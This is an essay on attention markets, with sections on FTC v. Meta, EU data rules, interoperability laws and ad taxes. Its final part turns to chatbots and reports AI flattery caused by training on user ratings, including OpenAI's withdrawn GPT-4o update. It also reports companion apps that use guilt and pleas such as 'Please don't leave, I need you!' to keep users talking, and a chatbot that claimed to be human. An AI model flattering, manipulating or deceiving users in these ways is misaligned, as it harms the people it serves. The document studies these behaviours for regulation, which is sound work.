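The law professor John Newman has proposed counting everything users give up, including their data. His *Attention Capitalism* (2026) rejects the idea that "market forces" made the trade in attention inevitable, and traces how property, contract, privacy, antitrust and tax law have treated it. On this view, a legislature that regulates the trade is revising earlier legal choices rather than intruding on a natural market.

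Truth on the Market's *Attention Markets*, which is critical of these scholars, says they blame the approval of harmful mergers on the law's failure to consider attention. Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 is the usual example. Instagram had no advertising revenue at the time, so an authority that looked only at ad sales would have seen little competition to protect.

The economists Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti are more concerned about shoppers. Their paper "Attention Oligopoly", introduced in the Chazen Institute's *The Marketplace for Consumer Attention*, argues that authorities need a different way to judge mergers between platforms. Suppose a new shoe brand wants to reach a woman who uses both Facebook and Instagram. While the two have separate owners, the brand can advertise to her through either. After a merger, one company controls both and can charge an established brand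 more for keeping the newcomer's ads from her, so she may pay more for shoes.

If half of all people used only Facebook and the other half only Instagram, the merger would change much less, because each company would already be the only way to reach its users. Total viewing time could be the same in both cases, so an authority would need to know which people use which apps.

In Prat and Valletti's model, a merger can lead platforms to sell fewer ads to newcomers, so a competition authority that looks only for increases in advertising could miss the harm. Parker and Bruni, in *Attention Oligopoly*, object that the model may not capture how platforms operate. For example, Meta auctions individual places in each user's feed, which makes it harder to sell a brand protection from its rivals.

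### Two apps and one hour

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) shows how competition could hurt users, whereas the theories above all treat it as good for them. In the paper's model, a person decides which apps to join and then divides her time among them. Each company chooses how addictive to make its app. A more addictive app is worth less to her overall, but once she has joined, each extra minute on it is more tempting. Habit can have this effect if past use means she needs more minutes to get the same satisfaction.

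Suppose she has exactly one hour each evening. In this invented example, her benefit from an app is

benefit = x(170 − x)/100, where x = minutes on the app − d

An app's addictiveness, d, is the number of minutes she has to spend on it before she gets anything out of it. Each further minute is worth a little less than the last, so she likes to divide her time between the apps. If she uses both, she spends 30 + (d of A − d of B)/2 minutes on app A and the rest on app B.

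| Situation | d | Minutes | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One app | 0 | 60 | 66 |
| Two apps, neither addictive | 0 and 0 | 30 and 30 | 84 |
| Only A becomes addictive | 10 and 0 | 35 and 25 | 72.5 |
| Both become addictive | 10 and 10 | 30 and 30 | 60 |

App A becomes more addictive and takes five minutes of a user's time from app B, and B then does the same to A. Each app ends up with the 30 minutes it started with, but the user's benefit has fallen from 84 to 60. Neither app becomes any more addictive, because the user would then delete it and get 60 from the other alone.

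She is now worse off than with a single app, whose owner would get her whole hour anyway and so would have no reason to make it addictive. If one company owned both apps, it would get the full hour however she divided it, and she could keep the 84.

The result depends on the user having only a fixed hour for apps. If she can stay up later, a single app gains by keeping her up, and she has no other app to turn to. Ichihashi and Kim find that competition then makes apps less addictive, because she can drop one and keep the others. In practice, the time people spend on apps is probably neither completely fixed nor completely flexible. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook, most of the freed time went to other apps, which suggests that apps mostly compete for time people would spend on their phones anyway.

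Ichihashi and Kim also find that limiting the total time a person spends on apps can make those apps less addictive. Companies that charge a flat price instead of selling attention have no reason to make their apps addictive, although users aren't always better off paying. When addictive features are expensive to build, companies could earn more if they all built fewer of them, so a rule that bound every company might benefit them too.

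*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives another example, in which Instagram's best response to more addictive rivals is to become more addictive too. Both results come from models, not measurements of real apps. The best evidence of how a real company responded to a rival emerged in court.

### The case against Meta

The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020. It had to prove that the company held monopoly power in some market, and that it had gained or kept this power by means other than outcompeting its rivals. The FTC argued that Meta had done so by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, although the agency had allowed both purchases at the time.

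The FTC called the market "personal social networking", meaning apps people use to keep up with friends and family. It included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, and treated TikTok and YouTube as entertainment. The definition was crucial because adding TikTok and YouTube would bring Meta's share below monopoly level.

Judge James Boasberg heard the case without a jury in spring 2025 and ruled for Meta on 18 November. He found that Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content. They spend most of their time on both apps watching videos, and the short videos, called Reels, are nearly identical to TikTok's.

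The evidence he valued most came from the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram over four weeks. Those he paid cut their use by about two-thirds. For each app, List divided its share of the freed time by its earlier share of people's time. If someone had spent 10% of her time on TikTok and moved 27% of the freed time there, TikTok would score 2.7. A score of 1 would mean that an app's share of the freed time matched its earlier share.

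| App | People paid to use Facebook less | People paid to use Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Snapchat, which the FTC considered Meta's closest competitor, scored lowest in both groups.

When bans or outages made one app unavailable, people spent more time on others. Nine months after India banned TikTok in 2020, time on Instagram there had risen by 150%, compared with about 25% in a weighted average of similar countries. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58% to 72% more than on earlier weekends. When Meta's own apps failed in 2021, TikTok gained the most time, followed by YouTube.

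The FTC replied that a monopolist can appear to have close rivals if it has already raised its price as high as customers will accept, because any further increase drives them to poor substitutes. Economists call mistaking these substitutes for close rivals the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about the packaging material. Boasberg thought the objection had little force here, partly because users respond so weakly to ads and partly because an outage removes an app instead of making it slightly worse.

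The FTC's expert also cited a 2017 Facebook outage, during which about 68% of the minutes lost from Facebook and Instagram did not go to other apps on the phone. The FTC inferred that users had no good alternative. Someone worried about overuse might welcome the same figure, since many people may have put their phones down. But when TikTok went offline in 2025, people still spent almost all of the lost time on their phones.

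Both sides' experts had reasons to favour a particular answer. Scott Hemphill, the FTC's expert, had urged the agency to investigate Meta before it hired him, using a presentation he had created with Wu and a Facebook co-founder. Boasberg doubted that Hemphill had weighed the evidence objectively. List later published the payment experiment with eight colleagues, four of them at the consultancy Compass Lexecon. *Time-Based Competition Defines Digital Markets* (2026), a summary of the experiment from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, reports that only 6% to 16% of the diverted time went to other social networks and argues that breaking up Meta would harm users. Random assignment makes the measurements of where time went fairly trustworthy, but the conclusion about a breakup also depends on economic assumptions.

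### Did Meta's apps get worse?

The FTC argued that Meta had in effect raised its price by making its apps worse. The agency pointed to more ads, lower ratings in user surveys and fewer posts by friends. Judge Boasberg found that the ads had become more relevant, that the ratings mostly followed news about the company, and that users saw fewer posts by friends because their friends were posting less.

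Boasberg also gave more weight to what users did than to what they said. Users told Meta that they wanted more posts by friends, but showing them 20% more or 20% fewer barely changed how long they stayed. Instagram users who had Reels spent 48% more time on the app than a group without Reels. He concluded that Meta was giving customers "what they want".

The two-selves model shows why longer sessions alone don't support the argument from choice. But people with Reels also opened Instagram over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. If the feed had only become harder to put down, people who foresaw the problem should have been less keen to open it. Some of the improvement was therefore probably real, though habit could have produced the same pattern.

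Competition also led Meta to introduce Reels, which it hoped would win back the time users were spending on TikTok. Meta did this even though Reels earned less per minute because it carried fewer ads. Users had fewer interruptions but spent much longer on the product. Either ordinary competition on quality or Ichihashi and Kim's mechanism could explain this. To distinguish between the two, Meta could have asked people in advance how much time they wanted to spend on Reels.

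The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* reports that Meta shows more ads to people who seem unlikely to use its apps less in response. Boasberg didn't regard this as proof of monopoly, because ordinary businesses also charge customers different prices, as cinemas do with student discounts. But the people who see the most ads may include many who find it hardest to stop using the apps.

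Boasberg accepted that Meta's apps could still be worse than they would be with more competition. He said this would be hard to prove directly, and that the FTC first had to show that Meta was a monopoly.

### The appeal

The FTC said on 20 January 2026 that it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). It argues that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta was a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case reached trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). He had relied on a statute that lets the FTC seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

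The date used to assess Meta's market power could decide the case, because Boasberg acknowledged that apps for keeping up with friends may have been a separate market in 2020. If the appeals court sides with Meta, a company could escape liability because its market changed during years of litigation, whereas a ruling for the FTC might mean a court has to break up a company over a monopoly that no longer exists.

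Meta responded to the FTC's appeal in August by saying that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported that the FTC was still pursuing the appeal in October.

Even if the FTC wins, the trial court would have to decide whether the purchases were anticompetitive. A forced sale of Instagram also might not make feeds less gripping. In the single-hour example, separate owners had a reason to make their apps addictive, but a single owner of both did not.

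### Limits on combining data

European authorities have made more progress by regulating what powerful companies do with data. Article 102 of the EU treaty bars dominant companies from imposing unfair terms on their customers, whereas American law generally lets a monopolist set harsh terms if it gained its position lawfully.

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites with people's Facebook accounts unless they freely agreed. It reasoned that Facebook was dominant in Germany, so people who disliked the terms had no real alternative. Facebook challenged the order, and a German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a competition authority could consider privacy law.

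On 4 July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority could find a breach of data protection law when examining abuse of dominance, if it cooperated with the privacy regulators. People can validly consent to a dominant company's use of their data, but they must be able to refuse without giving up the service. The company may have to offer them an equivalent version, if necessary for an appropriate fee. The court also doubted that a social network needs to personalise content to provide its service, but left the German court that referred the case to check this. The ruling comes close to regulating ranking, because a feed that personalises without consent would need another legal justification.

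Meta gave users more control over whether it combined their data, and the German authority closed the case in October 2024, more than five years after its order. Meta can still rank Facebook posts based on what people do on Facebook.

The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids most of that delay. Since March 2024, it has required the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, to get people's consent before combining personal data from separate services, and to offer a less personalised but equivalent version to anyone who refuses. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a gatekeeper is dominant or that its conduct harmed anyone, so it avoids the kind of dispute that decided the FTC's case.

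In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million, about ten hours of its revenue, for making people choose between a paid version without ads and a free version that combined their data for advertising. Meta later agreed to offer a free option with less personalised ads from January 2026. The change improves privacy, but Meta can still fund an endless feed with less personalised ads.

In the United States, users themselves have sued, claiming that Facebook's monopoly let it take their personal data without paying for it (MediaPost, *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims*, 2026).

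### Taking data and friends elsewhere

Portability can make it easier to leave a service by letting a user take a copy of her data to another one. But if she moves her photos to a new app, she won't see her friends' new posts there. Interoperability would let her keep in touch with them from the new app, much as people with different phone companies can call each other. It could therefore weaken network effects in a way that portability can't.

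The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to provide free, continuous and real-time data portability. It requires interoperability only for messaging, although its regular reviews must consider extending this to social networks. By November 2025 Meta was opening WhatsApp to two small European messaging services, BirdyChat and Haiket. This may help people who want a different messaging app, but it doesn't give them an alternative social media feed.

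The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (Utah Code, 2025) goes further. Since 1 July 2026, it has required social media companies to let users share their posts, contacts and reactions with other services through a freely available technical standard, and to let users notify other services when they post something new. The act passed the state's House by 64 votes to 1, according to Harvard's Ash Center.

In March 2026, before the law took effect, state senator John D. Johnson proposed repealing it in a draft published by the Utah Legislature. Legislators instead passed *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), most of which apply from July 2027. Users will be able to transfer only part of their data, and companies will need other people's consent before including their comments or reactions.

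Under the amended law, companies don't have to receive data. Suppose a student in Salt Lake City moves from Instagram to a calmer app. Instagram has to let her friends share their posts with that app, but it doesn't have to show them hers, so they may not see her posts unless they move too.

The need for consent reduces the benefit further. If a user has 200 friends in Utah and a quarter of them agree, she will see posts from 50. The law doesn't cover her friends in Idaho. These limits are hard to avoid, because a friend who shared a photo on Instagram didn't necessarily agree to share it with a start-up with weak security.

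Companies do not have to share their ranking systems or what they have inferred about users, so when a user switches, the new app has to make its own inferences about what she likes. The state can seek up to $2,500 for each violation but has to enforce the law within its existing budget. The law has applied only since July, so it is too early to judge whether it helps people switch.

### Middleware and Bluesky's feeds

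People might not need to switch platforms if they could replace only the ranking. In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", meaning third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content for the user. The group was mainly worried about a few companies' power over political debate. It doubted that breaking them up would help for long, because network effects could make one of the successors dominant.

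With middleware, the platform would still store posts and connect people, but a user could have a separate company, a newspaper or a charity choose what she sees. Someone who wanted to see less anger could select software like the extension Piccardi and colleagues used to move hostile posts down on X.

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has offered custom feeds since 2023. When someone opens one, Bluesky requests a list of posts from the feed's operator, whose software selects and orders them. Bluesky then fetches the posts and applies its own moderation. One feed can show bird photos, while another shows posts by friends who rarely write. Users have built tens of thousands of feeds, so it is technically feasible for a platform to let others rank its posts.

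Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, pointed out in 2021 that middleware, which lets other companies rank a platform's posts, would be harder to offer on Facebook because of problems with privacy, cost and technology. Bluesky's posts are public, while many Facebook posts are meant only for friends. A user who gives a ranking company access to her feed also gives it her friends' posts. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz that exposed the data of up to 87 million. Software that ranked posts on the user's own phone would reduce this risk, but it would have less computing power available.

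Somebody also has to pay for the middleware's computing and moderation. According to Boasberg's ruling, fewer than 0.01% of users in Europe had paid for Meta's ad-free version, at €5.99 or €7.99 a month, so few may pay for better ranking. If the platform instead shared its ad revenue with the middleware company, that company would also earn more when people spent longer on the platform.

Take-up may be low even if the software is free, given how few teenagers turned on Instagram's break reminders. Bluesky's users chose a small network, so they are probably keener on such options than most people. Platforms can also obstruct tools that reduce use. In 2021 Facebook banned Louis Barclay, who had made a browser extension that emptied people's news feeds by unfollowing everyone for them. A law would have to protect such tools without letting careless companies collect private data.

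### Taxing advertising

A tax on digital advertising would change platforms' incentives without directly changing the market or the feed. Austria has taxed online advertising at 5% since 2020, and Maryland adopted a tax of up to 10% in 2021. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a 50% tax for large companies.

In the opening example, an app earned $150,000 a day when people stayed for 30 minutes and $180,000 when they stayed for 36. Suppose the features that kept them longer cost $20,000 a day to build and run. A 10% tax would reduce the extra revenue from $30,000 to $27,000, so the features would still be profitable. A 50% tax would reduce it to $15,000, which is less than the features cost. But if they cost only $5,000, the company would keep them under either tax. A tax therefore mainly discourages expensive ways of holding attention, and would do less to discourage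 changing the weights in a ranking formula, which costs little.

A high tax might also push companies towards subscriptions, which would make their revenue depend less on how much time people spend on the service but exclude people who can't pay. A legislature could justify the tax as a source of revenue even if it didn't improve feeds. It would be hard to justify as a remedy for overuse alone, because it would tax an ad beside a recipe as heavily as one in an endless feed.

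### Which harms competition could reduce

Competition is most likely to reduce harms that people notice and dislike while using an app, such as intrusive ads, poor privacy or hard-to-find settings. A rival can advertise that it does better, and interoperability would let people try it without losing touch with people they know. Middleware could also help people who already want a less hostile feed.

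Competition can't be relied on to reduce overuse. A viewer with present bias may keep choosing the more gripping app and later regret it, so companies competing for her time will offer more of what she regrets. More choice also doesn't protect children, since TikTok's popularity led Instagram to compete harder for teenagers. Competition would only partly ease the collective trap, because a similar app would not satisfy students who wish nobody used TikTok.

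The two-app example suggests combining competition with rules on design. The user gets 60 when two apps compete without limits and 66 from a single app, but 84 when two apps compete and a rule keeps both from becoming addictive. Such a rule is harder to write in practice because nobody can measure d. Still, the example gives lawmakers who want to open these markets a reason to limit the most obvious ways of keeping people in an app longer than they planned, such as autoplay that restarts at night after someone has turned it off.

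## Chatbots and assistants that personalise conversation

A feed selects and ranks posts that other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for its user. A chatbot also has no endless page to scroll. The case against feeds therefore applies only partly to general assistants such as ChatGPT and to AI companions. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, describe AI companions as chatbots designed for personalised, emotionally engaging interactions.

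A chatbot can personalise its replies without a profile of the user. A woman who types that her sister has stopped speaking to her reveals more than a month of clicks would, and the chatbot can use that in its next sentence. Many chatbots also keep notes from past conversations. These save her from repeating her nut allergy every time she wants a recipe, but they make the chatbot seem to know her. A rule against profiling could remove the notes, but the chatbot could still flatter her or beg her to keep chatting.

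Chatbots can also simulate a relationship. People say goodbye to them, which they don't do with a feed, and some children confide in them. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds, in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it.

### Minutes and monthly fees

Some chatbots earn money from advertising, as feeds do. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free version and the cheapest subscription. Microsoft had already put ads in its assistant. Anthropic said the same month as OpenAI's test began that its assistant, Claude, would carry none. The companion apps PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed ads when De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard, studied them in 2025.

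Subscriptions create a different incentive, because the company pays for the computing power used in every reply. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each minute of conversation costs the company one cent. If she talks for 20 minutes a day, the company keeps about $14 a month. If she talks for an hour a day, it keeps about $2. The company therefore earns more if she talks less, as long as she keeps paying. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a flat fee removes the reason to make an app addictive, but a company selling a companion chatbot still gains if a subscriber becomes too attached to cancel.

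### How approval can reward flattery

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies. The chatbot produces several replies, a second model predicts how highly people would rate each one, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make replies with high predicted ratings more likely.

Suppose a user asks whether to quit her job to sell hand-painted umbrellas. A candid reply points out that her budget leaves out rent, while a flattering one calls the plan inspired. The numbers here are invented:

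reward = quality + w × chance of a thumbs-up

| | Quality | Chance of a thumbs-up | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.40 |

Once w passes 0.75, training favours flattery. A company can reverse such a change in a feed by resetting a weight, but a chatbot's training changes the model itself, so the company has to retrain the model or restore an old version. Everyone who uses the chatbot gets the flattery, including people who never rate a reply.

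In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, three days after releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped to weaken the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Trying to please users was enough to cause these problems, even without aiming for longer sessions, as with the party host in Kleinberg and colleagues' example.

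Developers now say that engagement is not their goal. When OpenAI announced its plans for ads in January 2026, it said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Under the constitution that Anthropic published the same month, which describes how Claude should behave, reliance on Claude is acceptable only if the person would endorse it on reflection. That is close to the standard for judging overuse of feeds. Outsiders can't easily check whether companies keep such promises in training, but a company that broke one by rewarding longer sessions could face a deception claim.

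### What happens when a user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) provide the clearest evidence of a chatbot design working against users' intentions in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a companion app and then say goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and classified the apps' replies to the goodbye.

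Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used guilt, neediness or another manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being, produced no such replies, and including it lowers the overall share to 31%. Advertising alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Replika had no ads but its rate was 31%, more than twice that of Chai, which had ads.

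The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies chosen at random. They could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| A plea not to abandon the chatbot | 42 | 0.9 |
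| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and anger explained some of the extra messages that the other replies drew. Expecting to enjoy the conversation did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who wrote back, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it, including one who offered to return after eight o'clock.

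This is stronger evidence than a company's data on session lengths, because participants had just said they were leaving, although the researchers had told them to say so. But a plea added only 26 seconds on average, and the experiment didn't test whether pleas increase use over weeks. A chatbot can also use the tactic only when someone says goodbye, which happened in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records. The share exceeded half in some of the longest conversations, so pleas may mostly reach the heaviest users.

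### Loneliness and persuasion

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports one of the largest trials of chatbots and loneliness, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

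The study's best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. All participants had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is better than having none.

Other trials are more reassuring. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier research, which found that companions can relieve loneliness by making people feel heard. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. After three weeks, they found no significant effect on participants' social lives.

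Trials of this size would miss rare, serious harms. If a companion seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial of 1,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including anyone harmed. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. The settlements don't prove that the chatbots caused the deaths, but the chatbots could have caused them even if their average effect on users is small.

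A chatbot could also use its place in someone's life to change their political views, though whether it does seems to depend on its instructions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's views when researchers instructed the models to argue for a side, but had no measurable effect otherwise.

When a chatbot argues for a side, part of the effect can last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour. For now, these results give lawmakers more reason to worry about chatbots instructed to campaign than about any slant a model shows without such instructions.

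### Rules for simulated relationships

Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, covers certain AI interactions. According to 张, the draft covered systems that simulate a human relationship to keep people talking, and would let adults switch such features off. An off switch is harder to define for a simulated relationship than for autoplay. A company would have to decide whether the switch removed only the chatbot's pleas to keep talking, or also the nickname, the jokes and the question about yesterday's job interview that may be why the user likes the app.

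The proposed KIDS Act sets a minimum age for social media accounts, but it relies mainly on design rules to protect minors who use chatbots. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that Article 14 would forbid chatbots from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The ban would apply to general chatbots as well as companion chatbots. Social networks and games could not activate a built-in chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use it. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

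Article 14 would also stop chatbots from drawing on a minor's past conversations by default, except where safety requires it. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before, which would be dangerous for the chatbot to forget. To apply this exception, a company would have to keep, or at least scan, the conversations that the rule restricts it from using. The article doesn't expressly cover training. A company could erase a child's chat history and still give her a model that flatters because it was trained on ratings from millions of other users, although the company would be responsible if the model's behaviour was likely to create dependency.

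California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion services to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early version of the bill also required companies to prevent chatbots from encouraging greater use, but legislators removed that requirement.

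SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, which may be hard to distinguish from other chatbots. Virginia's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* concluded that policymakers gain nothing by distinguishing companions from general chatbots that people use for companionship. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and objects that many copy age checks and bans that have been ineffective in social media laws. Reminders every three hours are open to a similar criticism, since TikTok's time prompts allegedly achieved little. Whitford (2026) reports that two Democrats in the US House proposed a more specific duty in July 2026, which would require developers to regularly assess whether their chatbots foster emotional dependence.

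The FTC has so far mostly gathered information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children, how they test for harm and how they make money from engagement. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a separate consumer protection investigation. CBS News reported that this investigation was about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Neither inquiry is a finding that a company broke the law.

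### A companion that pleads

A woman talks to a companion app most evenings. Near midnight she writes that she is going to bed. The app replies, as in the experiment, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" and she stays in the conversation.

**Consumer protection.** The FTC would have little trouble with the part of the unfairness test that weighs benefits, since a polite farewell costs nothing and people didn't stay for enjoyment. The injury to each user is small. An extra 26 seconds every night adds up to 2.6 hours a year, worth about 74 cents at the $0.28 an hour implied by Allcott and colleagues' estimates. For ten million nightly users, the total would be $7.4 million a year. The main obstacle is that an adult can avoid the injury by closing the app, although the claim would be stronger for a lonely 13-year-old.

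A deception claim would depend on whether she believed the plea. Adults who choose a fictional companion generally know that the software doesn't need them. The claim would be stronger if the app had told her it was human. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips records a Character.ai chatbot answering "Yes, I am" when asked in November 2026 whether it was human. Another chatbot, playing Oscar Wilde, also said it was human, but few people would believe that.

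European law looks more promising. The Digital Fairness Act would count her decision to keep talking as a transactional decision, and the experiment provides evidence of distortion, which is hard to obtain for feeds. The existing blacklist forbids traders from telling consumers that the traders' livelihood will be at risk unless the consumer buys something. A companion's plea exploits the same guilt without asking for a purchase. The proposed ban on repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision might apply if the app pleaded every night, but probably not if it pleaded once.

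Competition could discourage manipulation, since a user can switch to an app that doesn't try to stop her from ending a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies to goodbyes made people more inclined to quit an app and criticise it to others, especially when the replies were needy or coercive. But messages hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say kept people longest, and only 4% of those who wrote back reacted badly. Competition may therefore lead companies to use these hints instead of needy or coercive messages. Switching is also hard because of the app's memory of the user, rather than network effects. Even if she could export two years of conversations, another company's model might respond to them so differently that she felt she was talking to a stranger.

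A legislature could impose a design mandate requiring the app to accept a goodbye and send nothing more until the user returns. Inspectors could check compliance much as the researchers did, by sending a few hundred goodbyes and counting the replies that try to delay the user. The rule would not restrict the companion's warmth, so users would lose less than with an off switch for the whole relationship. A company could evade the rule by making the conversation more gripping before the goodbye, and only a broader duty such as Article 14 could address that.

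In the United States, such a rule would face a free speech challenge because whether the rule applies depends on what the reply says. The law on this is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over a 14-year-old's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

The rule would also need a safety exception, because "goodbye" can mean that someone intends to kill herself. The app should then try to keep her talking and direct her to help. Adults who want a melodramatic scene could ask for one in advance, as long as the app still let them leave when they stepped out of the story.
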